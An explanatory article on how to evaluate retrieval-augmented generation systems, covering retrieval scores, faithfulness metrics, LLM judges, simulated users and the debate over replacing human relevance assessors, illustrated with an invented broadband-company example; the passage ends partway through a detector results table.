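# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation with metrics, LLM judges and simulated users

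## What a RAG system does and how its answers go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers questions using documents that a search step fetches for each question. The model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and seldom covers a company's internal pages, so a RAG system supplies the missing information through search without changing the model. The retriever finds relevant passages, and the generator, which is the language model, writes an answer from them. Researchers introduced the name in 2020, and many chatbots that answer from help pages or legal databases now work this way.

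A RAG system is harder to score than a language model alone because either the retriever or the generator can cause a bad answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can retrieve useless passages and still answer correctly by guessing, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it. The final answer alone therefore doesn't show how well each part worked.

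### An invented example

The following firm, its pages and both systems are invented. A broadband company has four passages on its website:

- **P1.** Cancelling is free within 14 days of activation.
- **P2.** After that, cancelling costs 15 euros for each month left on the contract.
- **P3.** After a price rise, customers may cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice.
- **P4.** The shop's opening hours.

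A customer asks, "My price has just gone up. Can I cancel, and what does it cost?" The answer is in P3. System A retrieves P2, P4 and P1, in that order, and answers, "Yes, you can cancel, and it costs 15 euros for each month left." System B retrieves P3 first and answers, "You can cancel free within 30 days of the notice. Your deposit is refunded in five working days."

A retrieved passage supports System A's answer, but the answer is wrong, and a customer who believes it will pay a fee that the firm has waived. System B gives the right rule but adds a promise about a deposit, which none of the four passages mentions. The promise might be true, but nothing on the firm's pages supports it.

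### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system's documents are split into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 10 to 15 percent between neighbours. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations about documents, used 512 tokens and an overlap of 100. Large passages mix several topics, so they match any one question less closely, while small ones lose their context. For example, P2 opens with "After that", which readers can't interpret without P1. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a case from a working system. Asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system missed the passage with the answer because that passage refers to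 the Philippines only as "the country".

Next comes the index, which usually stores each passage in one or both of two forms. The older form records which words occur in the passage and gives rare words more weight:

$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{\text{number of passages}}{\text{number of passages that contain } t}$$

If we ignore word endings, "cancel" occurs in three of the firm's four passages and gets a weight of log(4/3), about 0.29. "Price" and "cost" occur in one passage each and get a weight of log 4, about 1.39. The customer's question contains all three words. P2 matches on "cancel" and "cost", and P3 on "cancel" and "price", so the two passages tie. BM25, the standard scoring formula of this family, also favours shorter passages, so it ranks P2, which is three words shorter but contains the wrong rule, slightly above P3.

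The newer form is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever computes an embedding for the question too and compares it with each passage's by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

Searching by meaning can match "my price has gone up" with "price rise" although the wording differs. A word index works better for exact strings such as product codes, so van Duijn and colleagues recommend running both.

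The retriever then returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Van Duijn and colleagues' sample code fetches 200 candidates, re-ranks them with a slower and more accurate model, and passes eight to the generator. Katsis and colleagues settled on five, which did considerably better than three. A larger *k* makes it more likely that P3 is included, but it also lets in more passages like P4, which can harm the answer. When Leung and colleagues' system had to name the stock exchange of a company called Retail Emporium, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York ranked high, and the generator answered "The New York Stock Exchange". It should have said that the documents do not contain the answer.

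The passages that reach the generator are called the context, and they go into its prompt with the question and some instructions. For the follow-up benchmark *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) told their generators to stay under 150 words, keep to the documents, use a fixed phrase when the documents held no answer, and ask for clarification when a question had several possible meanings. A well-built system logs the queries, the passages and the answer, since an evaluator can score only what the log contains.

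Some newer systems follow this sequence less strictly. In agentic RAG, the language model writes the search queries, inspects the results and searches again if they fall short. One answer may rest on several rounds of retrieval, and evaluators can also score the model's decisions about when to search.

### Where wrong answers start

Leung and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind, including re-ranking, and ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. A language model compared each answer with the correct one and marked 832 (27 percent) as wrong. The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort all 832 errors into 16 types across four stages. They also sorted by hand a sample in which they confirmed 377 errors.

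| Stage where the error began | Classifier (832 errors) | By hand (377 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into passages | 239 (29%) | 77 (20%) |
| Retrieval | 262 (31%) | 161 (43%) |
| Re-ranking | 59 (7%) | 46 (12%) |
| Generation | 272 (33%) | 93 (25%) |

The two columns differ considerably, and the classifier matched the human label on only 57.8 percent of individual answers, so the exact shares are not very reliable. In both columns, most errors come from stages before generation, two thirds by the classifier's count and three quarters by the human count. This is partly because the annotators assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, even when the generator also failed.

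System A's fault, called missed retrieval in this scheme, was the most common type, with 229 of the 832 errors. System B's fault, fabricated content, is the focus of public discussion of language models but accounted for only 34. That may be an undercount, because the classifier checked only answers already marked wrong. An answer like System B's, which states the right rule but adds a made-up promise, might well be marked correct and never be counted.

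Misreading was the more common failure in generation, with 178 cases. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, the generator gave one defendant's sentence correctly but answered that the other had the right to appeal.

The mix of errors varies with the documents and the questions, so a firm has to measure its own system to learn where it fails. Leung and colleagues found no splitting errors on a second set of questions, which was about Wikipedia pages that annotators had already cut into self-contained paragraphs. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), an analysis of a different system that refines its searches over several rounds, attributes 32.5 percent of failures to retrieval and 31.0 percent to generation. The retrieval share rose to 47 percent on TriviaQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, more of the failures were in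 the reasoning.

### What an evaluator can compare

For each question, an evaluator has at most four texts: the question, the context, the answer, and a reference answer that the evaluator accepts as right. For the broadband customer, the reference answer could be "Yes. After a price rise you can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice." Each of the usual metrics compares two of these texts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025), groups the metrics by the pair they compare. The most important ones are as follows.

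| Texts compared | What the metric measures | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Context and question | How much of the retrieved material is relevant, with more credit when it ranks first | Context precision |
| Context and reference answer | How much of the needed information the retriever found | Context recall |
| Answer and context | What share of the answer's claims the context supports | Faithfulness, or groundedness |
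| Answer and question | How directly the answer addresses the question, true or not | Answer relevance |
| Answer and reference answer | Whether the answer agrees with the reference, and how much of it the answer covers | Correctness and completeness |

A claim here is one checkable statement. System B's answer makes two claims, the rule and the promise. Microsoft's documentation for its evaluators describes groundedness as the precision of an answer and completeness as its recall, since a grounded answer contains nothing beyond the context and a complete one leaves out nothing important.

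Reference answers take a lot of work because someone who knows the subject has to write them. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a widely copied set of metrics, therefore uses only the question, the context and the answer. That makes testing much easier, but it can miss mistakes like the one System A makes. Its answer agrees with its context and addresses the question. The retriever never returned P3, so the passage is missing from the log, and nothing in the question or context contradicts the 15 euros. To see the mistake, an evaluator needs the reference answer or a person who has marked P3 as the relevant passage. System B's main rule matches the reference answer, but comparing its answer with the context exposes the problem with the deposit.

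### LLM judges and simulated users

Matching words is a poor way to compare texts when two sentences can state the same rule in different terms. An LLM judge can make the comparison instead. It is a language model that scores another system's output according to a prompt, usually with written criteria. It may return a number, choose the better of two answers, rank several, or write a critique; *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists these among the common forms. To measure faithfulness, Es and colleagues had a model break the answer into statements and judge, yes or no, whether the context supported each one. A judge can read thousands of answers overnight, but its verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but strongly favoured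 answers because of their position in the prompt.

A simulated user is a program that plays a person talking to the system under test. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define its behaviour by the task, the system and the user's characteristics, such as technical skill or preferences. A set of these characteristics is called a persona. Older simulators mostly picked from a short list of actions, such as clicking or skipping a search result. Testing a chatbot requires a simulator that can write whatever a customer might type. A language model can do this, but it may also write things no real customer would. Each user message and the system's reply make up one turn.

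### Why one question is not enough

Leung and colleagues studied only single questions, as do most RAG tests, but real customers write back. Suppose the broadband customer replies to System B: "The letter came five weeks ago. Am I too late?" The message contains neither "cancel" nor "price", so a retriever that searches with it alone has little to match. The relevant passages have also changed. The 30 days are over, so the fee in P2 applies unless the contract is brand new. P2 led to System A's wrong answer earlier, but it now contains half of the right one.

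RAG systems commonly have a language model rewrite a follow-up message into a question that stands alone, so that "its address?", after a question about Apple's chief executive, becomes "What is the address of Apple Inc?". Katsis and colleagues tested retrieval with such rewriting on conversations written by human annotators. The best retriever found 89 percent of the relevant passages among its top five results on first questions, but only 47 percent on later turns. Retrieval was harder on the telecom pages in Rosenthal and colleagues' benchmark than on most of its other material, at 39 percent against an average of 52, possibly because several companies have near-identical pages on the same subjects.

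However, the fall from 89 to 47 percent may partly reflect the questions themselves, since those asked later in a conversation may be harder. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, avoided this problem by asking the same 750 questions in two ways. Each question required several facts, and they asked it both whole and as a series of clues that a simulated user revealed turn by turn. Across ten language models and seven retrieval methods, revealing the question gradually lowered answer quality, measured as word overlap with the reference answer, by an average of 11.7 percent when the retriever searched with all the user's messages so far and 16.3 percent when it searched with only the latest. Retrieval is not the whole cause, since *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), whose method they adapted, reports an average drop of 39 percent on writing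 and coding tasks with no retrieval.

The losses were uneven, which matters to anyone choosing between systems. HippoRAG2 had the best score on whole questions and lost the most points in conversation, though it still finished first. Plain embedding search led ToG-2, a graph-based method, by one point on whole questions but trailed it by about 1.3 in conversation. These margins are small, but someone who tested only with single questions would have chosen embedding search over ToG-2.

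Replaying recorded conversations solves only part of this, because the user's next message depends on the system's last answer. After System B's reply, a customer may ask when the 30 days began. After System A's, the customer would more naturally ask how many months are left on the contract, and a recorded question about the 30 days would make no sense. *RAG-DIVE* (2026) proposes using a language model to write each user message during the test, with a checking step to filter out incoherent ones. Its successor, *MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026), extends the idea to questions that need several facts and reuses turns from earlier runs to save money. In tests on six RAG configurations, its performance trends agreed with those from the earlier simulator and from a fixed, human-written set of conversations.

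## Scoring the retrieved passages

In the traditional way to score a retriever, a person first marks which passages are relevant to each test question. A program then checks where those passages appear in the retriever's ranked list. Suppose someone at the broadband company marks P3 as the only relevant passage for the question about the price rise. System A returned P2, P4 and P1. System B returned P3 first, and we can assume P2 and P4 came after it.

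### Scores that need marked passages

Recall and precision count the passages marked relevant among the first *k* results. Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first such passage.

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } k}{\text{all relevant passages}} \qquad \text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages in the top } k}{k}$$

$$\text{Reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of the first relevant passage}}$$

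System A scores 0 on all three metrics. System B has a recall@3 of 1, a precision@3 of 1/3 and a reciprocal rank of 1. If P3 had come third, recall and precision would stay the same, but the reciprocal rank would fall to 1/3. Evaluators average each score over all the test questions.

Precision@3 can't go above 1/3 here because only one relevant passage exists. Reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant passage, so it is a poor fit for the customer's follow-up about the letter that came five weeks ago, because the answer needs both P3 and P2. Recall doesn't depend on order, but order matters less in RAG than in a search engine because the generator reads all *k* passages.

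These scores treat a passage as either relevant or not. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) uses grades instead, and gives a passage less credit the further down it appears:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$. A common set of grades comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes the four grades for TREC's 2024 RAG track. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the question, 1 if it is related but contains no part of an answer, 2 if it contains an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and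 3 if it answers the question and is dedicated to it.

On this scale P3 gets a 3, P1 and P2 get a 1, and P4 gets a 0. System A's DCG is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the best possible order gives 4.13, so System A's nDCG is 0.36. System B's is 0.88. Some evaluators replace $g_i$ with $2^{g_i}-1$, which gives a 3 seven times the weight of a 1 and changes the nDCG to 0.18 for System A and 0.94 for System B. Both versions give System A some credit for passages that can't answer the question.

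Recall is the hardest of these scores to measure, because the evaluator has to know every relevant passage in the collection. The firm can read all four of its passages, but the TREC collection has 113.5 million. The organisers therefore merge the top 20 passages from each competing system into a pool and judge only those, about 330 per question in 2024. They treat all other passages as irrelevant, so a new retriever gets no credit for a good passage that no earlier system found. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) suggests a method that takes less work for monitoring a live system: a language model labels the top *k* passages after each search. Those labels are enough to calculate precision and reciprocal rank, but to calculate recall the evaluator still has to know which relevant passages the search missed.

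### Documents, passages or words

These formulas can all count documents, passages or words, and the choice can completely change the result. Suppose P1, P2 and P3 all come from one page about cancelling. System A found the right page, so its document recall is 1. But its passage recall is 0, which explains the wrong answer, because the generator doesn't receive the rest of the page.

A passage can also contain only part of what the answer needs. P3 has 16 words: "After a price rise, customers may cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice." If the splitter cuts it after "charge", the first piece has ten of them. An assessor would probably mark that piece as relevant, which gives full credit to a passage without the deadline, but its word recall would be 10/16, or 0.63. Word precision shows how much of a passage is unneeded. A 300-word passage that contains all of P3 counts as a perfect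 hit at passage level, but its word precision is only about 5 percent.

Relevance marks on passages also become unusable when a firm splits its documents differently, because the old passages no longer exist. Marks on documents or stretches of text still work. Even then, recall@5 doesn't fairly compare a system with 100-word passages to one with 500-word passages, because the second gives its generator five times as much text. Evaluators can instead compare systems on the same number of retrieved words. TREC avoids the problem by making every team retrieve from the same set of passages. Each passage has ten sentences and starts five sentences after the previous one, so most sentences appear in two passages and a retriever can get credit for the same sentence twice.

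### Letting a language model judge the context

Marking passages by hand takes time, so the Ragas library, which grew out of a paper by Es and colleagues, uses a language model to judge them. The simplest version is the paper's context relevance score. The model copies from the context the sentences needed to answer the question, and the score is the fraction of the context's sentences that it copied. For System A, it would probably copy P2 and P1 but not the opening hours, giving a score of 2/3.

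Context precision takes rank into account. The judge gives each passage a verdict $v_k$, which is 1 if it accepts the passage at rank $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

$$\text{Context precision} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k P_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}$$

where $P_k$ is the share of accepted passages among the first $k$. A judge that sees only the question would accept P2 and P1, because both are about cancelling and what it costs. They are at ranks 1 and 3, so System A scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

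The result depends heavily on what the judge compares the passages with. Ragas' *Context Precision* has a reference-free version that compares them with the system's own answer, and another version that compares them with the reference answer.

| The judge compares each passage with | Accepted passages | System A's context precision |
|---|---|---|
| The question | P2, P1 | 0.83 |
| System A's answer | P2 | 1.00 |
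| The reference answer | none | 0 |

The middle row is the most misleading. P2 led the generator to the wrong answer, so a judge that checks whether P2 was useful for that answer will mark it as useful, and the retriever will get a perfect score for retrieving the wrong passage.

Context precision also measures the amount of irrelevant text less well than its name suggests. In the Ragas documentation's example, a passage about the Brandenburg Gate halves the score for a question about the Eiffel Tower when it comes first, but doesn't change it when it comes second. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ragR* that passages below the last useful one never affect the score, so a retriever that returned P3 followed by 50 copies of the opening hours would score 1. Ragas also has a version for marked passages, which divides the number of marked passages retrieved by the total number of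 passages retrieved.

Context recall always requires a reference answer, which Ragas' *Context Recall* uses as a substitute for marked passages because writing an answer is less work. The judge breaks the reference answer into claims and looks for each one in the context:

$$\text{Context recall} = \frac{\text{claims in the reference answer that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the reference answer}}$$

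The reference answer for the broadband customer contains two claims: cancelling after a price rise is free, and the customer has 30 days from the notice. Neither is in P2, P4 or P1, so System A's context recall is 0. But if the judge shortened the first claim to "cancelling is free", it might accept P1, which says only that cancelling is free in the first 14 days.

A context precision of 0.83 with a context recall of 0 means that the retriever found passages on the right subject but missed the fact that the customer needed. Changing the generator's prompt won't help. The firm should look further down the list for P3, which must be fourth because there are only four passages. Setting *k* to 4 would raise context recall from 0 to 1 and lower the question-only context precision only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. If recall is high and precision is low, the facts are in the context but below irrelevant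 passages, and better re-ranking is the obvious thing to try. If both are high and the answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in the generator.

These diagnoses depend on the judge's verdicts, which Rehman and colleagues tested on three documents, with 30 questions per document and five passages per question. They compared GPT-4o mini with two human annotators using raw agreement and Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two annotators agreed on whether a passage was useful 95 to 97 percent of the time, and the model agreed with them 81 to 88 percent of the time (κ of 0.59 to 0.72).

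On context recall, the model's raw agreement was 82 to 99 percent, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost every claim was supported. The researchers asked only questions that the documents could answer, so the retriever had usually found the evidence. On the anatomy textbook, the two people agreed on the claims with a κ of 0.88, but the model's κ with them was only 0.35. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a judge would notice a missing passage like P3.

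### Grading by sub-questions at TREC 2025

A grade from 0 to 3 works for short questions, but some questions have many parts. The 2025 edition of the RAG track used requests of two or three sentences, such as one about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset. Language models split each request into at most ten sub-questions, and people then corrected the list (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The sport request had nine. Assessors graded each passage by how many sub-questions it covered.

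| Grade | What the passage covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to the request |
| 1 | Related, general information, but no sub-question |
| 2 | One sub-question |
| 3 | Two or three sub-questions |
| 4 | Four or more sub-questions |

A passage describing sport as a mirror of society's values got a 2 because it covered only the societal impact. Another got a 4 for covering pay, business, society and the popularity of different sports, although it reads like a college course outline and covers none of them in depth. The scale therefore favours breadth over depth. It also grades each passage separately, so a retriever could return five passages with a grade of 4 that all cover the same four sub-questions and none of the other five.

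NIST's assessors had time to grade passages for 22 of the 105 requests. The track also invited teams to submit labels from their own automatic judges, and five groups sent in 36 sets. The best set, from the open model GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as the assessors for 34 percent of passages, with a κ of 0.21. Another set matched 32 percent but had a κ of 0.01, which is no better than chance. These percentages understate how well the judges did, because grading a passage 3 instead of 4 counts as a miss, just as grading it 0 would.

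The systems came out in a similar order despite this. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the share of system pairs that they order the same way and subtracting the share that they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The organisers report a high τ between the human ranking and one from a group of language models. By nDCG@30, both rankings have the same ten systems at the top and the same two in first and second place. They agree much less on the order within the ten. By the published scores, they order 11 of the 45 pairs differently, which gives a τ of only 0.51. These systems have similar scores, and 22 requests may be too few to separate them even with perfect labels.

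### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Researchers knew long before language models that people can disagree about individual documents and still rank systems in nearly the same order, since many of the disagreements cancel out over a set of questions. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite a comparison of two sets of human labels with a κ of 0.52 for agreement on individual labels and a τ of 0.90 for agreement on system rankings. They suggest a minimum τ of 0.9 for a language model that replaces human labelers.

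The dispute centres on UMBRELA, an open copy of the relevance judge that Microsoft developed for Bing. It prompts a model to grade one passage at a time against a question, from 0 to 3. *UMBRELA* (2024) reports significant correlations with human judgments on five years of earlier TREC data. Upadhyay and colleagues then ran it during the 2024 track on new questions, so the model could not have seen the relevance labels in training. UMBRELA and NIST's assessors both judged passages for 27 questions, and the researchers ranked 77 systems with each set of labels.

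| Score | τ for the systems' averages | τ within single questions, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing systems over a whole test set. They limited the claim to averages because the τ for nDCG@20 fell from 0.89 with 27 questions to 0.77 with nine, as the right-hand column shows.

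The model was also more lenient than the human assessors. Both gave the top grade of 3 to 263 passages, but the model gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessor graded 2. Some of the differences arose because the model inferred what a passage left unstated. One passage described the Roman general Marius without naming him, and the model gave it full marks while the assessor marked it irrelevant. Assessors also made mistakes. For a question about cancer rates on the east coast, one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, which the model rejected.

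Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and objected that the high τ depends on weak systems that any judge could tell apart from good ones. Among the best 20 systems τ was 0.51, which means the two sets of labels ordered roughly one pair of systems in four differently. The system ranked first with the model's labels ranked fifth with human labels. Differences among the best systems matter because researchers mostly use such tests to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. However, τ on closely matched systems will be low for almost any pair of judges, and only 27 questions had human labels. NIST did not have a second person judge the same questions, so nobody knows how much two human assessors would disagree about the top 20.

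They also object that the evaluation can become circular, because a program that judges whether a passage is relevant can also rank passages, so developers can build the judge into the retriever. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered a system designed to show this. It ranked its passages with GPT-4o's relevance judgments and came fifth according to UMBRELA but 28th according to the human assessors.

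Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar, by re-ranking each system's passages with UMBRELA's own labels. The systems improved when scored with human labels. But the human and UMBRELA rankings of the 60 best systems agreed less, with τ falling from about 0.84 to 0.63, and for the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. This is the worst case, because the same labels both ordered the passages and scored them. The team's other entry is a milder case. It re-ranked a baseline with a language model and rose from ninth to fourth with human labels and from seventh to third with UMBRELA's, so in that case the model's ordering was mostly right.

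Soboroff (2024) argues more generally, in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, that an evaluation treats its labels as the truth, so the best possible score goes to a system that reproduces them exactly. A retriever's score goes down if it finds good passages that the judge wrongly rejected. Soboroff accepts that this is also true of human labels, but they set the ceiling at human performance, which search systems have traditionally aimed for. When a model provides the labels, its own performance becomes the ceiling, and that model is probably also a component of the systems under test. A better model released later will seem worse wherever it disagrees with the old one.

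Soboroff makes an exception for a judge that knows more than the systems it scores, such as a model trained on human labels for the same questions. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues considered a similar exception for a judge too expensive to use as a retriever. They noted that developers could still run it on a short list of candidates, as Clarke and Dietz did in their re-ranking.

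*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that language models used as judges favour retrievers that are also based on language models. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a study in which models tended to accept passages that repeated the words of the question. P2, which repeats "cancelling" and "costs", could mislead a judge in this way. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites tests on Portuguese collections in which model labels and human labels ranked systems similarly by nDCG and reciprocal rank, but not by precision@10 or recall@10.

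*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model decides the cases where it is confident and people judge the rest. In Upadhyay and colleagues' 2024 study, having UMBRELA remove the passages it judged irrelevant cut the assessors' reading by about 40 percent. But the system rankings from this shared process were not noticeably closer to the fully manual rankings than those from UMBRELA alone, and the researchers concluded that the extra human work brought no obvious benefit. The comparison is loose because the shared and fully manual processes covered different questions. It also relies on correlations across all the systems, which Clarke and Dietz argue can hide disagreement about the best ones.

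The broadband firm wants to choose between two or three similar retrievers, and model labels are least reliable for this kind of choice. It would do better to mark the relevant passages by hand for as many questions as it can, and to use a model's labels for routine monitoring. If one of the retrievers re-ranks with a language model, the firm should avoid using that model as the judge.

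## Scoring whether the answer is supported by the passages

Faithfulness is the usual measure of whether the retrieved passages support the generator's answer. It requires no reference answer, so a firm can calculate it for every answer in its logs.

### Counting supported claims

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of the library's documentation, sets out three steps. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a judge decides whether each claim follows from the context, and a program divides:

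$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

In the documentation's example, the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer "born in Germany on 20th March 1879" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so it scores 0.5.

The two systems' answers to the broadband customer split like this:

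| System | Claim | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer can cancel | P2 |
| A | Cancelling costs 15 euros for each month left | P2 |
| B | The customer can cancel free of charge | P3 |
| B | The customer has 30 days from the notice | P3 |
| B | The firm refunds the deposit in five working days | none |

System A scores 2/2 = 1.0 on faithfulness and System B scores 2/3 = 0.67, although A's answer is wrong and B's answers the question correctly. Faithfulness measures whether the generator kept to the passages it received, not whether the answer is true, and A's generator did so. The fault was in A's retriever, which is why A's context recall is 0. Faithfulness is misleading only to someone who reads it as accuracy or uses it alone to choose between the two systems.

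In real systems, an answer can be faithful to the retrieved passages and still disagree with the reference answer. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five generators on 200 questions about telecom documents. The best retriever placed the correct passage in its top three for only 28.5 percent of the questions. Qwen3.5 9B had the highest faithfulness, 0.859, but scored only 0.303 for factual agreement with the reference answers. Qwen3 8B was less faithful, at 0.780, but agreed with the references more, at 0.380. The exact values are uncertain because the judge was GPT-4o mini working in Khmer. But when the correct passage is missing so often, a generator that sticks closely to its context will often repeat something that doesn't answer the question.

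### How the split changes the score

Splitting System B's rule into two claims was a choice, and other splits of the same answer that seem reasonable at first sight give different scores.

| How the splitter treats System B's answer | Supported claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for the rule, one for the deposit | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Two claims for the rule, one for the deposit | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
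| Two claims for the rule, two for the deposit | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Four overlapping claims for the rule, one for the deposit | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

The four overlapping claims could be that the customer can cancel, that cancelling is free, that it is free for 30 days, and that the 30 days start with the notice. System B could also raise its score from 0.67 to 0.75 by adding the shop's opening hours from P4, which is a supported claim. Each claim has equal weight, so padding the answer with supported claims reduces the effect of the invented promise on the score.

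*FActScore*, an older metric, splits long texts in a similar way and checks the claims against a source such as Wikipedia. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the metric's scores change with the splitting method. For one method, only 86 percent of the claims followed from the sentence they came from, and the paper recommends discarding the rest before checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) had people rate the splits of 25 model responses without knowing which method had produced each split. FActScore's splits left out little, but they scored close to zero for uniqueness, which is the problem in the last row of the table.

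More reassuring evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), for which two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had split from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, and three were missing. Thirteen could not be understood on their own, for example because they said "she" without naming the person. The check covered accuracy, but an accurate splitter can still cut very finely or very coarsely. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best degree of splitting depends on the model that checks the claims.

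A faithfulness score of 0.8 from one tool therefore isn't comparable with 0.8 from another. When comparing two systems with the same tool, the firm should keep the splitting prompt and model fixed, and be careful if one system writes much longer answers than the other.

### Testing a claim

The second step, deciding whether the context supports a claim, can be done in several ways. Ragas normally uses an LLM judge. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, recommends telling the judge to accept paraphrases but not outside knowledge, and to return one verdict per claim so that ordinary code can compute the score.

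A trained entailment model can replace the judge. It only predicts whether one text follows from another, so it can be very small. Ragas supports HHEM-2.1-Open, a free model with 110 million parameters from the software company Vectara.

Some tools use three verdicts instead of two. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric* separates claims that the context contradicts from claims that cannot be verified from it. System B's deposit promise is unverifiable. A tool that penalises only contradictions would score System B's answer 1.0, while one that also penalises unverifiable claims would score it 0.67, and both could call the score faithfulness.

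The last option is to ask for one verdict on the whole answer without splitting it. System A would pass and System B would fail.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared these methods on four sets of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or not. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a method's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50 percent. One set, FaithBench, contains article summaries on which earlier detectors had disagreed.

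| Method | Unit checked | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Ragas prompt | Claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, best other prompt | Whole summary | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | Claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Claim | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |

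None of these is good enough to settle an individual case. Checking claim by claim didn't help GPT-4o on average, though the prompts differed in more than the unit being checked. It did help both trained models on FaithBench. FaithBench is somewhat unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, because verdicts from both helped choose its articles.

The biggest improvement came from giving the judge examples. FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' method, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With nine such examples, o3-mini reached 84.0 percent on FaithBench, compared with 68.8 percent without them. But someone has to annotate answers for each source first. The broadband firm could do that for its 20 most common questions, but not for everything customers ask. GPT-4o and o3-mini are old, and a current model would probably do better with or without examples.

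### Recent detectors and the labels behind them

Human labels are less reliable than these percentages suggest. RAGTruth is a widely used set of RAG answers in which people marked each unsupported stretch of text. When annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of marked stretches rose from 86 to 865. A detector that found the other 779 would have been scored as raising false alarms under the original labels. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went on to relabel the whole evaluation set of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content as the original labels recorded.

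Their detector, also called RT4CHART, splits the answer into claims and checks each one against overlapping sections of the context, then against the whole context. It flags the answer if any claim is unsupported. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | 408 answers: precision / recall / F1 | 2,675 answers: precision / recall / F1 |
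|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.92 / 0.85 |
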